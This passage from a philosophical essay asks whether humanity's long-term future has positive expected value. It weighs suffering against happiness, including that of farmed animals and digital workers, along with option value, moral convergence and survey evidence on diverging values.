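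Limits between the low and very high cases are more hopeful. Suppose the halfway point is 10²⁰ star systems instead of one, making the curve n/(n + 10²⁰). Humanity then reaches half of the limit by putting 1% of its resources to the best use. Under separate aggregation, spending one part in ten thousand of resources on bads lowers the score by only about 0.01. With the relative values from the original sample allocation, where the workers' lives are neutral, the future scores 0.97. Large amounts of suffering still matter a great deal, however. If the workers suffer as badly as the best use is good, the score falls to 0.07.

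Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that raising the limit defeats the purpose of having one. Common-sense utopia around a single star would then score 10⁻²⁰, and the 0.001% gamble would again be far better. This is a real problem for anyone who adopted a limit to avoid favoring that gamble. It matters less to someone who thinks that a hundred billion people are a small beginning, but that a billion well-used galaxies are not a million times as valuable as a thousand.

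## If suffering can outweigh the good

People could use most of their resources well and still leave the universe worse than an empty one if they used the rest badly enough. On a bounded view with separate limits for good and bad, a single star system of misery can greatly reduce the future's value. On a linear view, the sign of the expected value depends on how much suffering people would cause, how intense it would be, and how heavily it should count against happiness.

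### The argument for a positive future

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that the good will probably outweigh the bad. They assume that the welfare of sentient beings is what matters and that it adds up across lives.

They first extrapolated from the present, modelling a future in which humanity settles space much as it is now, along with its farmed and wild animals. The total was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons (k = 1 in the earlier formula for the value of a mind) and negative when they weighted it by the square root of that number (k = 0.5). With k at 0.5, worms with as many neurons in total as one human count for about 17,000 times as much as the human. Small wild animals therefore dominate the total, which is negative because the model assumes that their lives are mostly bad. Several other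 inputs were guesses, and different guesses could also have flipped the sign.

Their second argument doesn't rely on today's animals. It has six steps:

1. Future people will have much more power to make the world as they want it.
2. They will still care about others as well as themselves.
3. What they want for others will tend to match what present people would want after careful reflection, or else concern unrelated things. It will rarely be the opposite.
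4. The powerful will look after themselves and will usually gain by cooperating.
5. Where the powerful are indifferent to powerless beings, such as animals and some digital minds, they will affect them only through side effects, which have no systematic direction.
6. Those who do care will create many more very happy minds than miserable ones, and deliberate effort produces far more welfare, good or bad, than accidents do.

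The third step depends on how specific an opposite preference would have to be. Future people may well not care whether some kind of being is free, but it would be much stranger if they specifically wanted it to be unfree.

The expected value of the future can be positive even if most futures aren't good. In a good future, people devote many resources to making valuable things. In a typical bad one, they are selfish or pursue things of no value, but few deliberately make anything bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect the value of bad futures to be fairly close to zero and that of good ones to be far above it. They conclude that the expected value is negative only on views that give suffering considerably more weight than happiness.

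The second step could fail if competition favors people who want only power. Brauner and Grosse-Holz respond by citing the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks competition will favor patience instead. Someone who wants to do good in a million years has as much reason to gather resources now as someone who wants to rule. But a dictator who expects to live that long has the same reason, so patience is only weak evidence of kindness.

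There is also a gap between the third step and the conclusion. If our descendants want what we would want after reflection, the future is good by the standards of those preferences, but the preferences themselves could be biased. Any civilisation that settles the stars will descend from people who wanted to go on living and have children, and its members may think life is worth the suffering whether or not it is. This is a reason for caution but not pessimism. A belief that helps people survive can still be true, and although comfortable people underrate pain, being in pain may also lead people to undervalue happiness.

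### Farmed animals and the direction of side effects

Farmed animals are the main evidence against the fifth step. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz's 2018 figures, three to four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish were alive for every person. They reported that 93% of farmed animals lived on factory farms and judged that the average life there was probably worse than no life.

Hardly anyone who buys chicken wants chickens to suffer. But breeders wanted more meat from each bird, and the chickens they produced may be in pain for their last two weeks because their joints can't support their weight. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves list factory farming and slave labor as side effects that did more harm than the intended effects did good, so it is hard to see why they treat side effects on the powerless as random.

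Some experts think farm animals have better lives than this. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk rate the welfare of caged hens and pigs as negative, but that of beef cattle, dairy cows and broilers as positive. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) cites their observations that broilers have plenty of food and water and that only about 5% die before slaughter. It also quotes writers who consider broilers the most wretched of all farm animals.

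Human effects on wild animals fit the fifth step better. Mogensen cites estimates that land vertebrates declined by an average of 28% over about forty years, and marine vertebrates by 22%. People caused these declines mostly without intending to. The declines may have prevented a great deal of suffering if wild animals usually live short lives full of hunger and disease, but they were a loss if those lives are usually good.

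The difference is that people use farmed animals, whereas most wild animals are bystanders. Space, comfort and slower growth cost money, so an owner who gives no weight to a hen's welfare will cut them until further cuts would reduce output. The owner still has reason to keep the hen fed, so her life won't necessarily be bad overall. But indifference to beings that people use systematically lowers their welfare when it conflicts with output, while indifference to bystanders may have no systematic effect in either direction.

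The usual reply is that people want meat, not the suffering involved in producing it. If plants or cell cultures can supply meat more cheaply, factory farming could end without anybody becoming kinder. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it more likely than not that animal farming will shrink substantially or stop. They also note that world meat consumption per head had been growing for more than fifty years, that cultured meat is hard to make, and that some people will refuse it. In Germany, meat consumption per head fell from 62.8 kg in 2011 to 59.2 kg in 2015.

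These obstacles matter for the next few decades but much less for the next million years. An advanced civilisation will hardly need to grow a whole bird, with a brain, to produce chicken breast. The greater worry is that people will find new uses for beings that can suffer. Someone who extrapolated from the abolition of slavery and the first animal-welfare laws would not have predicted factory farms.

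People could also take wild animals to other planets, for example by using insects to help make them habitable. Even a one in a million chance of stocking a million planets with as much wildlife as Earth would add, in expectation, as many wild animals as are alive today. Many conservationists would oppose efforts to reduce those animals' pain, because they value nature as it is. They wouldn't want the animals to suffer, but if wild lives are mostly bad, their preference would still produce enormous suffering.

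### Digital minds as tools

The most important beings of this kind may be digital. People might create conscious software to do their work, or simulate conscious minds for research and entertainment. If such minds greatly outnumber the people who use them, their welfare could matter more than everyone else's.

It is unclear what their lives would be like by default. We know about pleasure and pain only from animals that evolved, and evolution may have made pain the stronger of the two. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give further reasons for this, which they credit to Carl Shulman. Animals escape from pain as fast as they can and prolong what they enjoy, so they have less time to learn from pain, and it may have to be more intense. Animals also get bored or full, which stops them from pursuing one pleasure until they starve. Pain needs less of this protection, because an animal can't cheat as easily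 by finding a pain-relieving plant as it can by continuing to eat.

This need not apply to designed minds, so digital workers might not have our capacity for agony. Engineers could also make workers that enjoy their jobs, or leave out consciousness if the work doesn't require it. That would be the digital equivalent of cheap meat substitutes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that contented workers might be much more expensive if suffering improved performance, but they expect that people could avoid most of the suffering and keep most of the output, so a little concern for the workers would achieve a lot.

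People may not have even that much concern. Respondents to Dreksler and colleagues' survey favored protecting animals far more than protecting conscious AI systems, yet most farmed animals still live on factory farms. Engineers could also build an AI worker that shows no sign of distress, unlike a chicken, which can limp or scream, so people who would gladly pay for the worker's comfort might never learn that it was suffering.

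The analogy with farming is imperfect, though, because a farmer starts with an animal that can already suffer and has to spend money to spare it, while a software designer may have to do extra work to produce a mind that can suffer. Digital workers may resemble livestock if consciousness comes automatically with general intelligence, but if it takes a special design that adds nothing to output, indifferent owners would have no reason to pay for it.

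### Whether pain costs as much as pleasure

Shulman also asked whether pain and pleasure take equal energy to produce. If evolution explains why pain is stronger in animals, there is no obvious reason why a machine built to maximize one should get more intensity from each joule than a machine built to maximize the other. But nobody has built either kind of machine, so the best argument for equality is that we know of no difference.

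If they are equal and value has a heavy tail, it has two such tails. The best use of a unit of resources is worth 1, the worst is worth −1, and almost everything else is close to zero. Let g be the share of resources that goes to the best use and h the share that goes to the worst. If the worst use is r times as bad as the best is good, then:

value of the future ≈ g − r × h

Whether the expected value is positive or negative depends on who deliberately aims for the best and worst uses of resources. If the worst use is worth −1 and ordinary uses are within a millionth of zero, then even if 99% of all resources caused suffering by accident, the loss would be about 0.000001. Spending a hundredth of a percent of resources on the worst use would do a hundred times as much harm. Heavy tails therefore weaken the argument from farmed animals, since their owners don't try to make them suffer. They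 also make sadists and people who carry out threats much more important.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that 40 times as many resources will go to values like ours as to opposite ones. If all these resources went to the best and worst uses, the total would be negative only if r were above 40. In support of their guess, they point out that societies ban many ways of hurting others but few ways of helping them. If 5% of people want to torment some group and 95% want to prevent it, laws will usually stop most of the 5%. This protection may be harder to maintain if separate groups own separate galaxies, because the arrangement that lets one group fill its galaxy with hedonium could also let another fill its own with cruelty.

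The best outcomes may also be harder to reach than the worst. If a valuable world needs freedom, variety, understanding and several other things at once, people who aim for it will often miss, whereas pain may be terrible without any of them. In the earlier model with five evenly spread factors, people who aim for the good achieve 1/32 of the maximum on average. If a unit of resources spent on misery does its full harm, it would then cancel 32 units spent on trying to do good. If 40 units went to trying to do good for every unit spent on misery, the good would only slightly outweigh the harm.

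Hedonists have less reason to worry about this difference. If pleasure is the only good, it may be as simple as pain, and a sadist could be as mistaken as a hedonist about which computations are conscious.

### The sample allocation with suffering workers

The total can be negative even without deliberate cruelty. The sample allocation contains no sadists, but the suffering of its neglected digital workers can outweigh everything else if it is concentrated enough. Suppose human-like lives have a relative value of 0.01, things kept for their own sake are worth nothing, and the workers have a relative value of −b.

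| Use | Share of resources | Relative value per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like lives | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Things kept for their own sake | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Neglected digital workers | 0.09 | −b | −0.09b |
| The best use | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 0.017 − 0.09b |

The total is negative once b exceeds 0.017/0.09, or about 0.19.

| b | Total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.017 |
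| 0.01 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | −0.001 |
| 0.5 | −0.028 |
| 1 | −0.073 |

The second row describes workers whose lives are as bad, per unit of resources, as human-like lives are good. They barely affect the total. Their lives would have to be about 19 times as bad to make the future worse than nothing. This could happen without malice. As we saw earlier, a mind without a body might have five times as much experience per watt as an embodied person. If its misery were also four times as intense as ordinary human happiness, b would be 0.01 × 5 × 4 = 0.2, just enough to make the future worse than nothing.

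Uncertainty about whether the workers feel anything can have the same effect. If there is a 20% chance that b is 1 and an 80% chance that the workers feel nothing, the expected total is 0.017 − 0.018 = −0.001. The future would then probably be good, but its expected value would be negative.

The balance is so close because human-like lives are given such a low value. If they were worth 0.5 instead of 0.01, the total would be 0.36 − 0.09b, and b would have to exceed 4 for it to be negative. People who think ordinary happy lives achieve a fair part of the possible value have much less reason to fear a negative total, unless they also think suffering can be far more intense than the best happiness.

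Preventing the harm might take very few resources. Suppose the workers could do the same work without suffering if they used 10% more resources. The extra would be 0.9% of all resources, and taking it from human-like lives would lower the total by only 0.00009. If b is 0.5, preventing the suffering would remove a loss of 0.045 and raise the total from −0.028 to about 0.017. But somebody has to know that the workers suffer and be able to make their owners provide the extra resources.

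### How suffering weighs against happiness

So far, a unit of suffering has counted as much as a unit of happiness. If it should count ten times as much, the total turns negative once b, measured before the extra weight, exceeds 0.019. Philosophers have proposed more radical departures from equal weighting, and Mogensen examines what several of them imply about human survival.

Negative utilitarians hold that one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering, regardless of how much happiness each contains. On that view, any future that adds suffering is worse than nothing. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected in 1958 that the view implies that someone who could kill everybody painlessly ought to do so. Mogensen notes that Smart's argument depends on the extinction of everything that can suffer, since human extinction alone might leave more suffering behind. He adds that few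 philosophers today take negative utilitarianism seriously.

More of them accept the procreation asymmetry. On this view, adding a life that isn't worth living makes the world worse, but adding one that is worth living makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen shows that a future with a few miserable people isn't necessarily bad on this view, though it might seem so because the happy people contribute nothing to offset them. The numbers below give the lifetime welfare of each person who exists.

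| World | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | does not exist | does not exist |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

C seems better than B, because the third person gains more than the second loses. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B. But B differs from A only in having two extra lives worth living, so by the asymmetry A is not better than B. Therefore A isn't better than C, even though C includes a miserable life.

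Adding good lives can keep something bad from making the outcome worse overall, but it can also keep something good from making it better. A defender of the asymmetry will therefore struggle to show that a happy future would be better than no future. The happy future may be neither better, worse nor equal, which violates completeness and leaves the expected value without a sign.

On a critical-level view with the level set at 2, adding one person at 5 and another at −5 changes the total by (5 − 2) + (−5 − 2) = −4. Mogensen mentions a scenario by the economist Robin Hanson in which people copy digital minds for a single task and the copies last only minutes or hours. A copy with a mildly pleasant hour of life would probably fall below the critical level, so trillions of them could make the future worse than nothing even if none of them suffered.

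The total view implies that a world with any number of tortured people is better than a world of purely blissful people, provided the first also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. One way to avoid it is to hold that no amount of happiness makes up for the worst suffering. But then one victim would outweigh the happiness of 10³³ people, and even the smallest chance of such a victim would count against creating their world.

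Higher goods could also take priority over mild suffering. Mogensen describes a version of the total view that gives each life two numbers, one for higher goods such as understanding and one for lower pleasures and pains. We rank worlds by their first totals and use the second only to break ties. If a good human life is (1, 0) and a broiler chicken's life is (0, −1), one such human and a trillion broilers come to (1, −1 trillion), which is better than an empty world's (0, 0). The world would still be better than an empty one if the broilers were replaced by any number of mildly unhappy digital workers. But if torture makes a life's first number negative, enough torture could make the world worse than an empty one.

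In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, the philosopher Knutsson (2025) objects to the gamble for reasons that don't depend on whether the total good would outweigh the total suffering. It may be right to drive a little dangerously to get an injured person to hospital, but not to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls more intense pleasure a pure benefit, because it doesn't reduce anything bad. Filling an empty galaxy with happy people would also be a pure benefit. And if the future goes badly, the victims will probably be different people from those who would have lived in a good future. They would have faced a risk of extreme suffering for someone else's benefit, without being asked.

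This argument is about what we are permitted to do, so someone could accept it and still think the expected value is positive. It might also rule out too much, including having children, since every child faces some risk of extreme suffering and can't consent to it. Knutsson can reply that parents rarely act for a pure benefit and that the harm at stake in space is incomparably larger, but the difference between the two cases is then partly one of degree.

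### Whether survivors could change course

People who are unsure whether the future will be good may still want humanity to survive, because our descendants will know more and can stop if things look bad. Extinction would remove that choice. Bostrom and MacAskill have both argued that survival has option value of this kind.

Rozendal (2019) replies in a master's thesis, *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, that the option is worth little. To use it, our descendants would have to be able and willing to change course for moral reasons, but people that wise and well coordinated would rarely face a terrible future. The futures to worry about are those in which people are powerful but careless or divided, and those people would not use the option. Keeping the option open could also do harm, since it might let a small group end a future that was going well.

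Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree and illustrate the point with invented numbers. They suppose that good people and indifferent ones are equally likely to be in charge, and that reflection is equally likely to support a view focused on suffering or a balanced one.

| View after reflection | Indifferent people in charge | Good people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on suffering | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

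The average is −3.75. If good people can stop, they will, which changes the −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The −100 remains because indifferent people won't stop.

Even good people may find it hard to stop civilisation from spreading, because they would have to prevent every group from leaving for other stars and might be unable to recall ships that had already left. But they would rarely need to go that far. If they learned that digital workers suffered, they could redesign the workers and keep the rest of civilisation. The ability to correct mistakes may matter much more than the ability to end everything, but both help only if the people in charge care about the suffering.

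### Why someone focused on suffering might still want humanity to survive

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give further reasons to prevent extinction, even for readers who think the future will contain too much suffering. If humans died out, other beings might settle the same stars and treat the powerless worse. Much of the work that prevents extinction also promotes peace and prevents smaller catastrophes, after which the survivors might adopt crueller values. Knutsson likewise favors measures that reduce the risk of vast suffering whatever else they achieve, such as preventing the worst conflicts. These are reasons to support such work, but they don't make the human-directed future itself any better.

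Brauner and Grosse-Holz make another argument that does bear on the future's value. The universe may already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve, perhaps among animals on other planets or in forms we don't yet recognise. They suppose there is a 20% chance that we would come to see the universe as already full of things that matter, and that altruists would then use a quarter of their resources to relieve what is bad. On average, relief would take 0.2 × 0.25 = 5% of altruistic resources. If altruists use 40 times as many resources as people with opposite aims, and those people create as much suffering per unit of resources as altruists relieve, humanity would relieve about twice as much suffering as it caused.

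They describe the numbers as wild guesses, and the result depends on the ratio of 40 to 1. At 20 to 1, relief and harm are equal, and at 10 to 1, humanity causes twice as much suffering as it relieves. The calculation also assumes that altruists never add to suffering and that self-interested people have no effect on it. But an altruist who thinks life is precious might help a struggling alien species by spreading it to a thousand more planets, which someone focused on suffering would count as a harm.

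## If people come to want what is most valuable

In the sample allocation, 1% of resources go to the best use, and if the distribution of value is heavy-tailed, almost all the value comes from that 1%. That share could grow, because people may want different things once they are richer and have thought for longer, and those who already want the best use may gain influence over the rest.

### Self-interest and altruism

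*Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, 2013) describes two ways the future could turn out well. In one, people look after themselves, bargain with each other, and end up with a world that is good to live in. In the other, some people have altruistic values and use their influence to make the world good.

The growth of material wealth is an encouraging precedent for self-interest. Hardly anyone set out to enrich the whole world, but it became far richer because both sides of a trade can gain. Forethought describes one view on which moral value might grow in the same way. On this view, value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and anyone who has a good experience can tell directly that it is good. People looking for pleasant lives would then discover the best experiences by having them. But the best experiences may be impossible for anyone who remains human, just as a bat can't learn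 what a human life is like without ceasing to be a bat, and a self-interested person has no reason to build some other kind of mind to enjoy them.

People also produce some possibly valuable things as a means to other ends, such as the knowledge and engineering that almost any large project requires. But someone who buys books for the information in them will own fewer than someone who wants as many books as possible, so by-products alone are unlikely to bring the future close to the best feasible one.

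Christiano expects altruists to create most of the value even if they control only 1% of resources. Self-interested people have little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to make sure that those people are happy. They might instead fill the galaxies with machines that feel nothing, or with minds that strongly want to survive but don't enjoy being alive.

He also expects altruists to control much more than 1%, because competition favors patient people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite this argument. Patient investors save more and end up richer, and people who care about later generations may have more children to influence them. He therefore expects the most influential people in a thousand years to be the heirs of those who cared what would happen then.

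Christiano gives two reasons why evolution has not worked this way so far. Animals don't plan backwards from distant goals, so they survive by following immediate drives. Parents also can't copy their values into their children, just as a foundation can't preserve its founder's aims perfectly when it has to hire staff from the general population. Both obstacles would disappear if people could build successors, such as machine intelligences, that planned far ahead and kept their makers' values.

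Patience helps only if patient people want good things. Christiano thinks they mostly do, though he notes that his impressions come largely from academics and intellectuals. In his experience, people who think about the far future tend to want what others would praise, and rarely want a large part of civilisation's resources for themselves. He guesses that a future shaped by a mixture of humanity's long-term wants would be perhaps 10 times worse, by his standards, than one shaped by his own values, and probably not 1,000 times worse. If his values would achieve all the value possible, the mixture would achieve around 10% of it.

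### Whether patient people want good things

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests this argument with a model from evolutionary game theory. Let xᵢ be the proportion of people in group i, fᵢ the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ the average rate across the population. Then:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A group grows as a proportion of the population whenever it spreads faster than average. Crawford's example starts with 1% patient altruists and 99% people who care only about the near future. If the altruists always spread faster, their proportion approaches 100%. If they spread at a rate of 1.5 and everyone else at a rate of 1, they make up 60% after ten steps, where a step might be a year or a decade. At a rate of 1.1, they grow much more slowly. Crawford says they reach 5% within seven steps, but his equation gives about 16.5 steps.

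He then adds fanatics, who also care about the distant future but want something Christiano would find terrible. His examples include Nazis, Maoists and religious fundamentalists. The fanatics start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. The figures in the table come from his equation.

| Steps | Altruists, if there are no fanatics | Altruists, with fanatics | Fanatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |
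| 5 | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 60% | 18% | 71% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 1.2% | 98.8% |

The altruists briefly exceed 20%, then almost disappear. Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage permanently. In another of his examples, some fanatical group is always spreading faster than the altruists, but each grows only in a short burst and otherwise declines, so the altruists still overtake them all. The altruists' ideas may appeal to more people in peaceful and prosperous times, while fanatics recruit well when people are frightened or want a strong group identity.

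A group's influence also depends on more than its size. Altruists may reason better and cooperate more readily, which would give each of them more influence. Fanatics are more willing to seize power and silence opponents, so even a small group of them could be a serious threat. Crawford concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign probabilities to these outcomes.

In the model, the result depends strongly on small, lasting differences between patient groups. If altruists and fanatics both spread at a rate of 1.5, the altruists keep their initial five-to-one advantage and approach 83% of the population. Christiano never claimed that competition favors kindness over other long-term aims, so his optimism depends on that initial ratio and on no rival group spreading faster for long. Nobody has measured what patient people want, and impressions of academics are weak evidence of it.

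Crawford also doubts that patience brings influence. People with short-term aims can change the distant future without trying. His example is Donald Trump withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement. Patient altruists may be more hesitant, because they know how much is at stake, how little they can predict, and how likely they are to be wrong about values.

### Whether great wealth makes people generous

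People might also become more altruistic without any change in who has influence. Most people want some things for themselves and some for others. They run out of useful things to buy for themselves fairly quickly, but there is nearly always someone else to help, so they will probably give away a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. Forethought expects that advanced technology could make the people in charge millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. At that level of wealth, even people with only a weak wish to do good might spend most of their money on it.

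Suppose someone's satisfaction is a × ln(x) + y, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they give away. Another dollar adds a/x if they spend it on themselves and 1 if they give it away. They will therefore spend on themselves until x reaches a, then give away the rest. If a is $1 billion, a person with $1 billion gives nothing, but a person with $1 trillion gives 99.9%.

Today's billionaires are a rough test. Forethought estimates their total wealth at $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. Wealth also correlates very little with the proportion people give, and within rich countries the richest may give a smaller proportion.

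The $50 billion is an approximation that MacAskill bases partly on the $190 billion that people with more than $30 million gave in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so they would have given almost $50 billion if everyone in the group gave in proportion to their wealth. He adds that giving may be 20% to 50% of what billionaires spend, because they reinvest most of their income. That would put their total spending at only $100 billion to $250 billion a year. They may give some of the reinvested money to charity later, so the 6% figure could understate how much they eventually give.

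The figures do count against the simple formula. They better fit a person whose satisfaction is a × ln(x) + b × ln(y), for whom giving also becomes less rewarding the more they give. That person gives away the same proportion, b/(a + b), at every level of wealth. But even billionaires are poor compared with someone who owns a galaxy, so we may not be able to infer much from their behavior about what such a person would do.

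A more fundamental difficulty is that some selfish wants have no limit. Someone might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies, or keep building shrines to themselves. Others care about rank and want larger works of art than their rivals. Two such rivals could keep adding to their collections forever without either getting ahead.

In the formula, let each dollar spent on shrines add m to a person's satisfaction. If m is 0.99, the trillionaire builds no shrines. If m is 1.01, the trillionaire spends almost $1 trillion on them and gives nothing away. Great wealth therefore goes mostly to whichever want is slowest to be satisfied, and a tiny difference can decide whether that want is generous. How much moral value is lost also depends on what the person wants. A hedonist would see considerable value in blissful copies, though less than in hedonium,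 and none in shrines that nobody enjoys.

Generous people can also put their money into the wrong things. Someone who has always wanted to spread a particular religion or preserve wild planets may do so without ever asking whether something else would be better. Forethought expects extreme wealth to increase the share of resources that people spend altruistically, but does not think this is a strong reason to expect that most resources will go to altruism or that altruists will agree on what is best.

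### Whether reflection would bring agreement

For moral convergence to produce a great future, most people with power would have to reach the right view and act on it. Forethought distinguishes two ways of being motivated to do good. Some people help the poor and would continue even after learning that something else was better, while others help the poor because they think that is best, and would switch if an argument convinced them otherwise. If nearly everyone were in the second group and reasoned well, it would hardly matter who was in charge, and even a dictator might create a great future. A surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's essay believed this.

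People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, but largely because they serve almost any aim. Theories of wellbeing agree about them for much the same reason. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation and the church gave up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

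More reflection could move people's moral views further apart. MacAskill pictures these views as points on a plane that all start in the same place and then wander at random. The average distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so 10,000 times as much reflection leaves them 100 times as far apart. But this assumes that nothing draws the views together, which is the point in dispute. If good arguments pulled views even weakly towards one place, the average distance would eventually stop growing.

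Far better advice would help with some disagreements. People who disagree about euthanasia, for instance, may only expect different effects from legalizing it. Superintelligent advisers could correct many such mistakes, and might let each person explore what they would believe after millions of years of thought. But people could choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, or ignore what they learn. Forethought gives the example of someone who will buy their partner a birthday present even though they may suspect that, after endless reflection, they would no longer favor their partner over a stranger.

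### If there are moral facts

If moral realism is true, agreement is more likely, since everyone would be looking for the same facts. How much more likely depends on how people could find those facts.

Non-naturalists think moral facts are neither physical facts nor facts about what anyone wants. Such facts cause nothing, so they can't lead people to the right view, and anyone who holds it may just have been lucky. A non-naturalist could reply that numbers cause nothing either, yet mathematicians agree about many theorems. But mathematicians can check each other's proofs, and nobody has a comparable way to settle whether equality matters in itself.

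Naturalists hold that moral properties are part of the natural world, like mass or charge, and that people detect them through something like empathy or introspection. Humans who share this ability should tend to agree, but descendants who redesign their minds could lose it. Kantian constructivists hold that anyone who reasons in a certain way is committed to certain moral conclusions. Our descendants would reach those conclusions only if they reasoned in that way and began with the right concepts. Similar conditions apply to nonhuman minds.

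Even if everyone agreed about what is right, they might not act differently. If moral facts don't depend on human wishes, the best future may strike nearly everyone as alien or repellent. Forethought considers two accounts of how moral beliefs affect motivation. Internalists think that believing an act is right always gives a person some motivation to do it. If so, people might avoid finding out what is right, as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. Externalists think a person can accept a moral claim and feel no motivation to act on it, like someone who agrees that they should give to charity but never does.

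Neither problem is certain to arise. People sometimes do things they find unpleasant because they believe they should, and a future full of unfamiliar joy may become more attractive once they have experienced some of it. But realism gives more reason to hope that people will know what is best than that they will do it.

### If there are no moral facts

If value depends on what people want, they should find it easier to care about what is valuable, but they have less reason to agree about what that is. Other people clearly won't come to share your present preferences, including your special concern for yourself.

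Ideal reflection may not lead people to the same values either. Someone who doubts that there are objective moral facts will probably also doubt that there is one objectively correct way to reflect. People would have to choose how much to trust their intuitions, how much to value simple theories, and how far to move from their initial views. If they choose differently, they could end up with different values even if none of them makes a mistake.

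Forethought uses the term "free parameters" for the questions that reflection leaves open, such as which experiences are best and what size of mind produces them most efficiently. Suppose there are 20 such questions, each independent of the others and with two possible answers. If people split evenly on each, the chance that two of them agree on all 20 is about one in a million. If 90% of people favor the same answer to each question, the chance is only about 2%. If the distribution of value is heavy-tailed, one wrong answer could lose nearly all the achievable value.

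An antirealist might hope that the nature of pleasure will settle some of these questions. Perhaps everyone would eventually favor the mental states that most strongly attract whoever is in them. MacAskill replies that people value some experiences they find unpleasant, such as intense exercise. He adds that a strong desire doesn't prove that its object is good, since experimenters have made mice strongly desire painful stimuli. The pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a problem and knowing that your child is happy may also share no quality that could serve as a measure.

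Some readers told MacAskill that after reflection they would still want other people's preferences to be satisfied, so disagreement wouldn't trouble them much. He answers that enough reflection may change both them and the others almost beyond recognition. A six-year-old can be just as sure that a classmate will be a best friend forever. The readers still have a reasonable point. As in the flat case, people who value what others choose, or who are indifferent between strange futures, need less agreement, but that doesn't make agreement more likely.

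### The record so far

Past changes in values are somewhat encouraging. Almost every country has abolished legal slavery, and attitudes to women, civil rights and democracy have changed enormously. But people judge past values by the ones they hold now, so many would see any sequence of changes that led to their current values as progress.

Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread because of who won particular wars, because they suit industrial economies, or because countries that trade with each other gain from conforming. These explanations would give little reason to expect further improvement. Progress also looks less steady from some moral viewpoints. The US fertility rate fell below four in the late nineteenth century. If it never had, the country would have over a billion people, and a total utilitarian might consider the absence of those additional people an enormous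 loss. Past progress also owed much to women and enslaved people who protested and organised on their own behalf, which farmed animals can't do and digital workers might not do.

The World Values Survey gives a more systematic picture of recent changes. It began in 1981 and asks people around the world about religion, family, work and politics. Its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places societies on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. In *Cultural Evolution*, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart attributes much of the movement along the second scale to economic and physical security. People who grow up feeling safe give less priority to conformity and more to choosing how to live.

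Christian Welzel, who helps coordinate the survey, is optimistic. Leuphana University Lüneburg's *New World Values Survey* (2023), which announced the latest map of 111 societies, reports his view that later generations become more secular and self-confident in their moral values as populations grow richer, better educated and longer-lived. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural differences, reports that emancipative values, which put individual freedom above obedience to the group, rose in almost every nation in one of Welzel's analyses. They rose fastest in knowledge economies.

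But countries' values can move in the same direction almost everywhere and still grow further apart. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave between 1981 and 2022. They converted the answers to 40 questions to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely the country averages were spread. The spread increased over time for 27 of the questions. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for euthanasia, and 42% for the importance of obedience in children.

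Some of their examples show how this happened.

| Question | Countries | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is obedience an important quality in children? | Australia, Pakistan | 39%, 32% | 18%, 49% |
| Is divorce justifiable? (0 to 1) | Australia, Pakistan | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.74, 0.15 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (0 to 1) | Canada, Hong Kong | 0.49, 0.29 | 0.74, 0.44 |

Canada and Hong Kong both became more tolerant of homosexuality. Each place's score rose by about half, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. This could be temporary, since if both continue in the same direction, the gap should close as Canada approaches the top of the scale. Australians and Pakistanis moved in opposite directions on obedience, which is harder to explain as different stages of the same change.

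The countries in the survey changed from round to round, which makes comparisons between the first and last rounds less reliable. Jackson and Medvedev therefore also looked at 33 countries with data from each of three decades. These countries' values were further apart in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, but there was no significant difference between the two later decades, so divergence seems to have slowed. Neighbouring countries have become more alike, and the researchers found no general trend in disagreement within countries.

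MacAskill cites the study but says he has not vetted it and the result could depend on which values researchers choose and how much weight they give each one. The questions also didn't cover what people would do with a galaxy. I think the study is good evidence that trade, travel and rising incomes don't reliably bring moral agreement within forty years, but much weaker evidence about whether people would agree if they had thousands of years and far better ways to reason.

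### Decisions made before people agree

Convergence that takes thousands of years will be too late if people make irreversible decisions first. They might permanently divide up the galaxies, or give lasting power to institutions that nobody can reform. Forethought calls this early lock-in, and also warns of beliefs that discourage their holders from reconsidering them.

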